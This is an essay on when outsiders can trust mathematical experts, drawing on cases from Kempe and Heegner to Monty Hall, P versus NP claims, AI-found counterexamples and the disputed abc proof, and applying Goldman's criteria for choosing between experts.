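Kempe planned to build up from smaller maps. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so one can remove that country, colour the smaller map, and put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. If they use all four, one has to free a colour by recolouring part of the map. Kempe would start from, say, a red neighbour, find all the red and blue countries connected to it by a chain of red and blue countries, and swap red and blue among them. The swap causes no conflict, because no country bordering this group is red or blue.

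When the country has four neighbours, one such swap always frees a colour. When it has five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, and he missed that the first can change the group of countries the second relies on. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a mathematician at Durham, published a map on which the two swaps together give the same colour to two countries that share a border. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours in another way, so it disproves Kempe's step but not the theorem.

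Kempe admitted the mistake, and Heawood used part of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved, with the help of a computer, that four are enough. Mathematicians had accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years, but the theorem was true.

### Correct arguments that specialists rejected

Specialists made the opposite mistake about Kurt Heegner, a German who worked in both electronic engineering and mathematics. His theorem concerns number systems larger than the whole numbers. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger systems. Adding √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, lets 6 factor as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians knew of nine systems built from square roots of negative numbers that keep unique factorization and, following Carl Friedrich Gauss, suspected there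 were no others. The last of the nine, built from √−163, explains why x² − x + 41 is prime for every whole number x from 1 to 40. Leonhard Euler noted this pattern in 1772 (Goldfeld, 1985, *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields*).

Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved in 1934 that there is at most one more such system, and in 1952 Kurt Heegner published a proof that there is none. Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, describes him as a private scholar who never held a university appointment. Other mathematicians did not accept his proof, usually objecting that it relied on an unproved conjecture of Heinrich Weber's. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls that specialists reaffirmed this verdict at a conference in Boulder in 1963.

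Alan Baker and Harold Stark then solved the problem by other routes, in 1966 and 1967. Several mathematicians went back to Heegner's paper only after that, and found it sound. The paper uses Weber's conjecture, but not in the part that proves this theorem, and Stark calls the objection "absolutely false". The objection had stood for about fifteen years, and Heegner died in 1965, before the reversal.

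Heegner's critics had named the step they objected to, as good critics should. Anyone with the training could have checked where the paper uses Weber's conjecture, but apparently few did. Stark had come across the paper as a doctoral student in 1963, and he writes that the Boulder verdict was fortunate for him, "if not for mathematics", because he could finish his degree.

Louis de Branges of Purdue University waited only a few months for specialists to confirm his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that if a function of the form z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … never takes the same value twice inside a circle of radius 1, then the coefficient of zⁿ is at most n in absolute value. Early in 1984 de Branges circulated a proof inside a book manuscript of several hundred pages. He had previously announced important results that turned out to be wrong, and few specialists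 wanted to spend weeks checking this one. That spring he took it to Leningrad, where the members of a seminar worked through it with him and confirmed that it was correct. The version he published in 1985 is sixteen pages long.

Mathematicians doubted de Branges because of his record and the length of his manuscript. No one had pointed to a gap in the proof, and the doubts ended once some specialists read it.

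### The letters to vos Savant

Experts made a more embarrassing mistake about the Monty Hall puzzle, because the whole argument for switching fits in a paragraph. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant may then switch. In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant told readers of her column in *Parade* magazine that the contestant should switch. About 10,000 people wrote to her, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates, and most, including several professional mathematicians, said she was wrong. They thought the two remaining doors must be equally likely to hide the prize.

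She was right, and the proof is short. The host knows where the car is and always opens a door that the contestant did not pick and that hides no car. With probability 1/3, the car is behind the contestant's door, and staying wins. With probability 2/3, it is behind one of the other two doors. The host must then open the one without the car, so switching wins.

The proof depends on the host's rule for choosing a door. If he opened one of the other doors at random and happened to miss the car, the chances would indeed be even, because he would miss it every time the contestant had picked the right door (1/3 of all games) and half the time otherwise (half of 2/3, also 1/3). Vos Savant's critics could have pointed out that the reader's question had not spelled out the rule, but most told her that she had made an elementary error.

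The dispute lasted some months and faded as schoolteachers, at vos Savant's suggestion, played the game with their classes and others simulated it on computers. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, is said to have accepted the answer only after he saw a simulation.

By vos Savant's count, 65% of the letters from universities were against her. The share of all academics who got the puzzle wrong may have been lower, because people who agreed with her had much less reason to write. Still, the letters show that trained people can be certain and wrong about a five-sentence argument, at least when it contradicts a strong intuition.

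### The claims that specialists rightly dismissed

Collections of such stories give the impression that specialists often reject good proofs, but to judge how often, one also needs to know how many bad proofs they rejected. Such a list exists for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a correct answer. *The P-versus-NP page* (Woeginger, 2016) lists 116 entries, almost all of them papers that claim an answer. Woeginger writes that experts have verified and accepted only one paper on the list, and it does not settle the question. In that paper, Mihalis Yannakakis replies to Ted Swart, who had claimed in 1986 and 1987 that P equals NP because certain linear programs solve a hard problem quickly. Yannakakis proved that any symmetric program of the kind Swart used must be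 enormous, so the approach could not have worked.

Many of these claims can be shown to be false without relying on experts' judgment. Wikipedia's *Talk:P versus NP problem* quotes a count of 62 purported proofs that P equals NP and 50 that it does not, so at least 50 of the 112 claims are false whichever answer is right. The count is slightly inflated by at least one joke (P cannot equal NP, because otherwise someone would already have found the proof) and by several authors who appear more than once. Some authors found their own mistakes. Frédéric Gillet, for example, announced in October 2013 that P equals NP and a month later added a comment that his method does not work. Other papers on the list passed journal peer review, so publication is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than it may seem.

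These dismissals are weaker evidence of specialists' skill than their number suggests, because many specialists never read the claims. Computational Complexity's *Debunking proofs* (2009), a post on a blog about the field, explains that refuting them is not worth most researchers' time, especially after a few arguments with the authors. Lipton's *In praise of pnp proofs* (2014) disagrees with the general attitude that such proofs must be wrong and reports that he and his co-blogger Ken Regan spend a good deal of time on them.

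In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson advises readers to ignore the author's credentials, because judging by them has led to "catastrophic mistakes", and to scan the manuscript for warning signs instead. The most useful sign involves satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions can all be met at once, where each condition has the form "at least one of these three things is true". Nobody knows a fast way to solve this problem in general, but it is easy if each condition mentions only two things. A proof that the three-part version is hard must fail for the two-part version, and if the author can't say where it fails, the proof is almost certainly wrong. Aaronson was fairly sure that every attempt he had seen failed this test.

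The list also contains no correct answer to P versus NP, so it cannot show how often specialists reject correct proofs. It does show that the 30% starting chance in the earlier examples is far too high for an unsolicited proof of a famous conjecture. Suppose that one such claim in 100 is correct, and that specialists dismiss 99% of the flawed ones and half of the correct ones. A dismissal is then only about twice as likely for a flawed claim as for a correct one, so it is weak evidence that a claim is flawed. Yet a dismissed claim has only about a 0.5% chance of being correct, mostly because its starting chance was only 1%.

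The figure of half is for correct proofs of famous conjectures by people whom specialists have reason to doubt, which is the group that matters to a bystander. It would be absurdly high for all of mathematics, since journals publish tens of thousands of papers a year and very few of their correct proofs ever meet serious resistance. The smaller group contains very few proofs, and Heegner's and de Branges's are both among them. We also know about such cases only because somebody vindicated the author, so a correct proof that specialists rejected and nobody reread is still counted as a failed proof.

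### Experiments on mathematicians' judgement

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether an author's name affects how persuasive readers find an argument. They asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to read three arguments online and rate from 0% to 100% how far each one persuaded them. The arguments were an informal one about the digits of π by the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, a picture that J. E. Littlewood had used to support a theorem about fixed points, and a formal textbook proof about the size of the nth prime number. For each argument, the researchers randomly chose whether to tell the reader who had written it.

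Readers who saw Gowers's name rated his argument 8 points higher on average. Littlewood's name raised the mathematicians' ratings of his picture by 17 points but did not raise the students'. Many students commented that a picture is not a proof, and one called proving something with a graph "a cardinal sin". The source made no difference for the formal proof, which both groups rated around 80%.

The textbook may have had too little prestige to sway readers, so Inglis and Mejia-Ramos repeated the experiment with 71 mathematicians at American universities, replacing the textbook proof with a harder one by the well-known mathematician George Pólya. Pólya's name made no difference either. They then asked 214 more mathematicians how persuaded they were that each claim was true, based only on the information in the argument. Gowers's and Littlewood's names still raised the ratings, though Littlewood's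 had a smaller effect than before.

They conclude that an author's authority affects only the doubt that remains after someone has read the argument. This is not obviously a bias, because a picture doesn't settle whether it can be turned into a proof, and Littlewood's opinion is evidence about that. It also fits Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority, since the authors' names stopped mattering when readers could follow every step.

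The experiments are less informative about cases like Heegner's, because all three arguments in each experiment were respectable ones by respectable authors, and the comparison was with no name, not with an unknown or disreputable one. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes a smaller but more relevant study, in which nine mathematicians were interviewed and judged six arguments, supposedly by fellow mathematicians or by undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. One possible reason is that readers assume a colleague could fill in a missing step, but see the same omission in a student's proof as a gap.

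Mathematicians also disagree about whether a proof is valid when it has no author's name attached. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The respondents disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and respondents who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

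It would be surprising if so many professionals could not follow a piece of first-year calculus. The split between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that they disagreed about how much a proof may leave out. If so, experts reject some proofs because they need another paragraph, not because they are wrong, and a bystander who hears only the verdict cannot tell which reason applies.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. The mathematicians agreed strongly on typical proofs that used standard methods. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

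### What specialists expected of open conjectures

A specialist who says that a conjecture is probably true is making a forecast, and Mizrahi's evidence against experts is strongest for forecasts. Mathematicians' forecasts were hard to test until 2026 because so few famous conjectures had been settled.

| Question | Open since | What most specialists expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True | True |
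| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 in its general form | Probably true | False in three or more dimensions, open in two |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | True | False |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 2 | 9/4 |

The Jacobian conjecture is about functions that move the points of a space by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squashes space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can move every point back to where it started. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the eminent twentieth-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner each claimed a proof in which others found subtle errors. It is hard to say how firmly specialists in general believed the conjecture.

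On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Readers can check with arithmetic, without relying on an expert, that this function sends the points (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Confirming that its determinant is −2 everywhere takes a longer but routine calculation.

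Some of the evidence for the conjecture covered only two dimensions, where it may still be true. Computations had confirmed it there for polynomials up to degree 100. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who thinks the counterexample mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials".

### Why nobody looked for a counterexample

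We have much better evidence of what specialists thought about the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would be less than n raised to that power once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

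Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shorter version of the disproof and their individual reflections. Noga Alon writes that Erdős's conjecture was commonly believed, and he thinks every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Gowers, another of the nine coauthors, writes that he had worked on it a little and never thought of trying to disprove it.

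He also explains why. The unit distance conjecture implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances a set of points must have. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved that second conjecture, so it seemed likely that somebody would eventually prove the first. This was reasonable, since a true consequence gives a claim some support, but false claims can also have true consequences, as the unit distance conjecture did.

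Thomas Bloom thinks that most of the effort over eighty years went into proving the conjecture. If so, the lack of a counterexample was weak evidence that it was true, because few people had looked for one. Bloom says that to find one, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős had said he believed it, think that Erdős's grid could be generalised to more complicated number systems, and know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to generalise it.

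Jacob Tsimerman got part of the way by briefly looking for a counterexample with number systems of this kind, but he was wary of letting their complexity grow without limit, which the solution requires. Will Sawin points out that the most natural generalisation gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever number system one picks, so a mathematician who tried it would see no sign that the choice mattered. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, the number of pairs grows like n to the power of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so nobody could have noticed the pattern by drawing points or searching small sets with a computer.

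Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine of them could have found a counterexample by searching for as long as the nine spent studying the AI's solution. She adds that without that solution, no one had a particular reason to assemble such a group. So the specialists probably had the ability to find out that they were wrong but did not use it, partly because of their shared forecast.

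### The exponent that was not 2, and the hypothesis that held

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, and later researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many of them expected the true value to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer has n² entries. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the company's AI proved in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4. So those who expected further progress were right, but those who expected the exponent to reach 2 were wrong. They had relied on decades of steady improvement, which did not show where the exponent would stop falling.

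Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude proved it. The hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and computers had already checked more than ten trillion of them. Littlewood, whose name had added 17 points to a picture's rating, was wrong about this, the most famous conjecture in his field. In 1962 he wrote that he thought it was false and saw no evidence for it. He had good reason to distrust calculations, since in 1914 he had proved that a pattern which holds in every table of prime numbers ever computed must eventually fail.

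### Which errors come to light

A disproof does not always show that specialists were mistaken. Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that any object with an unusual property refutes the claim that no such object exists, but people call it a counterexample, rather than an example, only if they had good reason to believe the claim. In August OpenAI announced the first non-sofic group, a symmetry structure that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense, and called it a counterexample in a section heading of its paper. Gowers would call it an example. He doubts that many experts, if any, had strongly believed that all groups are sofic, and the literature already contained proposals for building one that is not.

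OpenAI proved that certain multicolour Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network, grow faster than exponentially. Many people had expected exponential growth, but not every expert was wrong. Gowers was neutral, and when he once worked on the problem he tried to prove the faster growth.

Gowers also observed that the most famous problems AI had solved by then had almost all ended in examples or counterexamples. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists two less publicized conjectures that were also disproved in late July, the thirty-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. Gowers suggests that models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and try many approaches that a human would judge unlikely to succeed. That suits some ways of searching for examples very well. He wrote this in August and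 expected the pattern to change quickly. By the end of November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the lower bound on matrix multiplication, both of which are claims about every case.

A tally of the conjectures AI settles in one year can make expert opinion look much worse than it is, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. Suppose specialists expect 100 open conjectures to be true and are right about 90 of them. If AI refutes five of the ten false ones in a year and proves nine of the 90 true ones, five of the 14 settled conjectures (36%) will have gone against the specialists, although they were wrong about only 10% of the original 100.

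Conjectures still open after many decades are not a fair sample either. Suppose 95% of new conjectures are true, and within eighty years mathematicians prove 80% of the true ones and refute half of the false ones. Of 1,000 conjectures, 190 true ones and 25 false ones then remain open, so the share of false ones has risen from 5% to about 12%. Specialists should therefore become somewhat less confident in a conjecture as attempts to prove it fail. Gowers says this often happens, and that after enough failures mathematicians start to feel that a statement has no particular reason to be true. It did not happen with unit distances, perhaps because attempts to beat Erdős's grid had failed for just as long.

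Wood also warns that a celebrated success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. For human experts, we often lack a record of what they believed before a question was settled. William Gasarch has polled computer scientists on P versus NP, and a large majority expect that P does not equal NP. For most other conjectures, anyone who wants to know how many specialists were wrong has to rely on what those specialists remember having thought.

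## When the experts themselves are divided: the disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Specialists agreed on a mistaken verdict on both Kempe's proof and Heegner's, and later agreed on the correction. They have never agreed about the proof of the abc conjecture that the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released in 2012, so a bystander who wants to defer to the experts has to decide which of them to believe.

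### The conjecture

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. For each sum, d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15 the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330, far more than c. In most sums d is likewise larger than c. But for 5 + 27 = 32 the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, slightly less than c.

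Sums in which c exceeds d are rare, but there are infinitely many of them. Examples are 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 728 = 729, and every higher power of 9 gives another. The conjecture allows for them by raising d to a power slightly above 1. The exact statement, given in O'Neil's *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have c greater than d to the power 1 + ε. The sum 5 + 27 = 32, for which d is 30, is an exception for the power 1.01, because 30 to that power is about 31.04, but not for 1.02, which gives about 32.11.

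A proof of the conjecture would have many consequences, including a weak form of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof of the full theorem takes more than a hundred pages. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 4 and x, y and z have no common factor. Then d is at most xyz, which is less than z³, while c is zⁿ, which is at least z⁴. So c is greater than d to the power 4/3, and the conjecture allows only finitely many such cases.

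### From the 2012 papers to publication

In August 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, released four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), from which he derives the conjecture. Project LANA (2026), a team trying to check the theory with the proof checker Lean, says the papers were hard to read because they were very long, full of new terms, and dependent on a large body of his earlier work. From 2015 his colleagues and others held workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that many people at the Oxford workshop were new to the theory and tried hard to understand it, without a breakthrough.

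In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then released a manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, arguing that the proof fails in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. The theorem describes an elaborate construction, and the corollary uses it to obtain the inequality that leads to the abc conjecture. Scholze and Stix thought that small modifications would not save the strategy. Mochizuki answered that they had merged objects that he keeps apart, and so simplified his theory into a different one.

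The journal *PRIMS*, which Mochizuki's institute runs, accepted the four papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Few people changed their minds. *Latest on abc*, a blog post about the acceptance, quotes Scholze as saying that his judgement "has not changed in any way" and Kedlaya as saying that mathematicians' opinions had hardly changed since 2018.

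### What may be treated as the same

Project LANA gives a simplified account of the strategy. One can build an elliptic curve from any sum a + b = c, and Mochizuki wants an upper limit on a certain positive number x that belongs to the curve. He can get this limit by showing that some multiple of x is hardly larger than x. For example, if 11x is at most x + C, then x is at most C/10.

To make such a comparison, Mochizuki takes two copies of the relevant arithmetic and joins them by a "theta-link", which matches a large multiple of x in one copy with x in the other. The link preserves only part of the arithmetic. Project LANA illustrates this with the whole numbers and the polynomials with coefficients modulo 3, where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Both systems have infinitely many primes, and in both every nonzero element is a product of primes, up to a plus or minus sign. Any pairing of the primes in one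 system with those in the other preserves multiplication but not addition, since 1 + 1 is the prime 2 in the whole numbers and −1 in these polynomials. Anyone who uses the pairing therefore has to keep track of which system each element comes from.

Sizes are real numbers, so the theory contains several copies of the real number line, and the dispute is about whether one may treat these copies as the same. Scholze and Stix did so, and drew a diagram with two routes from the same starting point to the real line. One route leaves the scale unchanged, and the other multiplies it by the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to a limit set by a prime number that Mochizuki fixes in advance. For the prime 11 there are five squares, and their average happens to be 11. Putting this factor into the inequality can make the routes agree, but the inequality then becomes roughly 11x ≤ 11x + C, which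 is true for every x and so places no limit on it.

Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, compares this to merging the numbers 2 and 3. Since 1 + 2 = 3, merging them gives 1 + 3 = 3, an absurd result that comes from the merger and shows no fault in addition. He also complains that Scholze and Stix say they are confident that restoring the details they left out would change nothing, but never prove it.

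The complaint is fair, but the comparison doesn't establish his point. It shows that a bad identification can create a contradiction, but not that this one is bad. The numbers 2 and 3 are different, whereas any two copies of the real line have the same structure. Whether merging those copies loses something depends on how the rest of the construction uses them.

### A third position, and the state of the dispute in late 2026

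In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, holds that every mathematical assertion of Scholze and Stix is false and that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete. The proof needs many distinct versions of the arithmetic of the same numbers. According to Joshi, Mochizuki asserts without proof that these versions exist, while Scholze and Stix noticed the gap but wrongly concluded that they cannot exist. Joshi says that his own papers construct them and, together with Mochizuki's, prove the abc conjecture.

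Mochizuki does not want this help. In a report from October 2025, without naming Joshi, he likens the preprints to text made up by ChatGPT, on the ground that their author has not published in the fields they draw on. He is much more welcoming to Lean in the same report, writing that formalizing the central constructions is "entirely straightforward" in theory, though it might take several years. By April 2026, he had presented skeletal Lean code for the disputed step in *On the Formalization of IUT*.

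Project LANA had been working on the same step independently. Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University in Japan leads the project, and its other core members are Kedlaya, Hoshi, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz had already led a large formalization in Lean. From their first intensive meeting, in February 2025, the members ran into an obstacle they came to call the "wall". As they describe it in their interim report of July 2026, Mochizuki needs two ways of relating one copy of the real line to another, one direct and one by a long reconstruction, to agree for some permitted choice of data. They say this is "not manifestly false", but they have no proof of it.

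They accept that the diagram Scholze and Stix drew does not work, and that the factor needed to repair it would be too large. But they do not think Mochizuki's argument uses that diagram. As they understand him, he calculates one size in two ways on the same side of the theta-link and never compares sizes across it. They also found his statement that certain objects are "linked" empty as it stands. If it means only that some structure-preserving match between them exists, it is true of any two objects of that kind.

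The project has given no verdict on the theory. Many of its members think the original paper contains no proof that one could formalize, but they could not all agree even on that.

On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and many other number theory results with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he had released only the statements, with a placeholder where each proof belongs. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) counts 41 Lean files. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that there were no proofs yet and said he expected them shortly.

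When the proofs appear, they may settle the conjecture, but they will provide little evidence about whether Mochizuki's argument is correct. Someone who thought his proof had a 5% chance of being correct and the conjecture a 90% chance of being true should raise the first figure only to about 5.6% on learning that the conjecture is true.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

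A novice cannot follow most of the arguments over Corollary 3.12. Goldman suggests watching the debate itself, since an expert who answers every objection is more likely to be right than one who lets objections stand. Mochizuki does well on that test, because he has written several long replies and says that Scholze and Stix have refused many offers of further discussion. But experts also stop replying when they think a matter is closed, and people with hopeless proofs often keep defending them. Looking at what each side concedes is more useful. Mochizuki agrees that the diagram fails, so a novice who hears that Scholze and Stix found a contradiction can ask whether it lies in his argument or in their simplification of it.

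The critics outnumber the defenders. Goldman warned, however, that followers who would accept whatever their leader said add nothing to the leader's word, and both camps have this problem. Most of the mathematicians who defend the proof in public have worked with Mochizuki or learned the theory from his circle. As for those who sided with the critics, Joshi (2024), in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, thinks they accepted the critics' manuscript so readily because nobody in Kyoto had given them satisfactory explanations or examples. Kedlaya says that a widespread belief in the inconsistency was one reason why efforts to understand the theory stalled. So the mathematicians who reject the proof have reached far fewer independent verdicts than their number suggests. The Oxford participants' failure to follow the theory is better evidence, because it came more than two years before Scholze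 and Stix went to Kyoto. Failing to follow a proof is not the same as finding a gap in it, but one would expect a correct proof to win over more outsiders in that time.

Third parties help the novice more. Goldman included credentials in this category, but they do not separate the experts here. Scholze won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2018, and Mochizuki had a high reputation long before 2012. But some third parties have appraised the dispute itself. Kedlaya came to think that a miscommunication had produced the appearance of inconsistency, and he considered the theory's status unresolved. Topaz says that the team can state its difficulty precisely but cannot get past it, and he does not know whether the fault lies in the proof or in the team's understanding. A novice who believes them should drop the idea that Scholze and Stix refuted the theory, but should also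 doubt that anyone has shown the published proof to be complete.

Everybody involved has something at stake. Mochizuki has worked on the theory for decades, and his institute's journal published it. Joshi concludes that both sides are wrong and that his own papers supply the remedy, which favours his own work. Scholze and Stix have no rival proof to protect, though they would be embarrassed to have misread Mochizuki's. Project LANA has ties to the theory's supporters, since Hoshi is Mochizuki's colleague and Kato wrote a popular book on the subject. The position of its main backer, Nobuo Kawakami, is less clear, because in 2023 he also offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory. A team with such ties might be expected to lean towards acceptance, so its failure to confirm the step carries more weight than the same report from known sceptics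 would.

Track records are Goldman's most promising source of evidence in general, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. They are less helpful in this case. In the 1990s Mochizuki proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in anabelian geometry, the field from which his theory grew. In 2020 Scholze challenged others to formalize a difficult theorem from his recent work, and Commelin and Topaz's team did so in Lean by July 2022. These records show that both men can prove theorems, but nobody knows how often Scholze is right to reject other people's proofs, or how often Mochizuki is right when he says that his critics have misunderstood him.

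### Taking sides

Some textbooks forbid relying on only some of the authorities when they disagree. If that is right, someone outside the dispute may not cite Scholze and Stix against the proof or Mochizuki for it. But applying the rule here treats the experts as divided over a single claim, when they split differently over different claims.

| Claim | Mochizuki | Scholze and Stix | Joshi | Project LANA |
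|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published papers contain a complete proof | Yes | No | No | Many members doubt it |
| The Scholze–Stix objection defeats the argument | No | Yes | No | Not by itself |
| Someone can repair the argument | It needs no repair | Not by small modifications | Yes, his own papers do | No position |

Joshi, Scholze and Stix, and many members of Project LANA agree that the published proof is incomplete. Their agreement is more valuable because they disagree about almost everything else. Joshi can hardly have copied his verdict from people whose every assertion he calls false. A bystander who followed the rule would have to ignore this agreement because Mochizuki and his colleagues dissent.

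The exception for a lone dissenter does not settle the matter, because some mathematicians have studied Mochizuki's theory for years and accept it, and the journal's referees presumably accepted it too. But the opinions of his supporters and critics do not all carry equal weight, and it seems better to ask how each person reached their view than whether enough people disagree for the experts to count as divided.

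The rule also leaves the bystander's own opinion unclear, because refusing to take a side does not make the chances even. If he would have given the proof a 30% chance of being correct before hearing from any expert, equally strong verdicts for and against it leave him at 30%.

The rule works well for the question of whether someone can repair the argument. Either answer would be a forecast. The experts contradict one another, and Project LANA, which has studied the step most closely from outside, declines to answer. A bystander has no good reason to adopt any one of these opinions.

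### Who counts as an expert on a new theory

Mochizuki's supporters can reply that most of these people are not experts on the theory, and that because it is new, only those who have studied it for years can judge it. Mochizuki himself sets a high standard for expertise. He does not count Joshi as a professional in the relevant fields, because Joshi has not published research in recognized journals on two of them, p-adic Hodge theory and the anabelian geometry connected with IUT.

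This is partly right. Skill in a neighbouring field can mislead, and people who studied the theory early on warned newcomers against carrying over their existing intuitions. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, whose *Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop* (2015) summarize the Oxford meeting, is an expert in arithmetic geometry, the part of number theory to which the conjecture belongs. But the theory was then three years old, and nearly all such experts were novices in it. De Branges, too, had to wait for a seminar willing to work through his proof with him.

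If only people who have mastered the theory may judge it, and accepting the proof is the usual sign of mastery, then someone who rejects the proof will usually not count as an expert. Suppose that 100 able mathematicians start to study a theory. If it is correct, 60 give up from boredom or lack of time, and the other 40 stay and accept it. If it is flawed, 90 stop when they reach the flaw, and the other ten miss it, stay and accept the theory. Either way, everyone who stays accepts the theory, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. The number who stayed would be evidence, since four times as many stay if the theory is correct, but supporters who cite the insiders' unanimity leave out everyone who gave up.

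Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote about the case three months after the papers appeared, argued that a proof is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. It is sensible to make the author responsible for explaining the proof, since any other rule would let an author make demands on everyone's time. But her definition of proof is wrong, because Heegner's proof was correct even though it convinced hardly anyone.

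A better test of expertise would be whether a critic can explain the theory, up to the disputed step, in a way that its defenders recognize. This test doesn't depend on whether the critic accepts the proof. Project LANA comes close to passing it. Hoshi, who accepts the proof, spent more than a year explaining it to the other members, and he admits that many of them still feel there is "some insurmountable wall" before Corollary 3.12. When Topaz wrote out the logic leading to that point, Mochizuki's group built its own code on his outline, which suggests that they thought it stated the problem fairly.

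The project's members call their collective knowledge of the theory immature, so a defender can still say, perhaps correctly, that they need more time. But the defender should then say in advance how much study would be enough, and whose failure to follow the step after that much study would count against it. Otherwise, a defender could use the same argument just as well for a flawed proof.

### Why this disagreement has lasted

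Mathematicians have other long disagreements, but most concern the rules of reasoning. In the early twentieth century L. E. J. Brouwer rejected proofs that assume every statement is either true or false, and some mathematicians still avoid that assumption. Both sides can still agree on which proofs use it, so each can read the other's work and identify what it does not accept.

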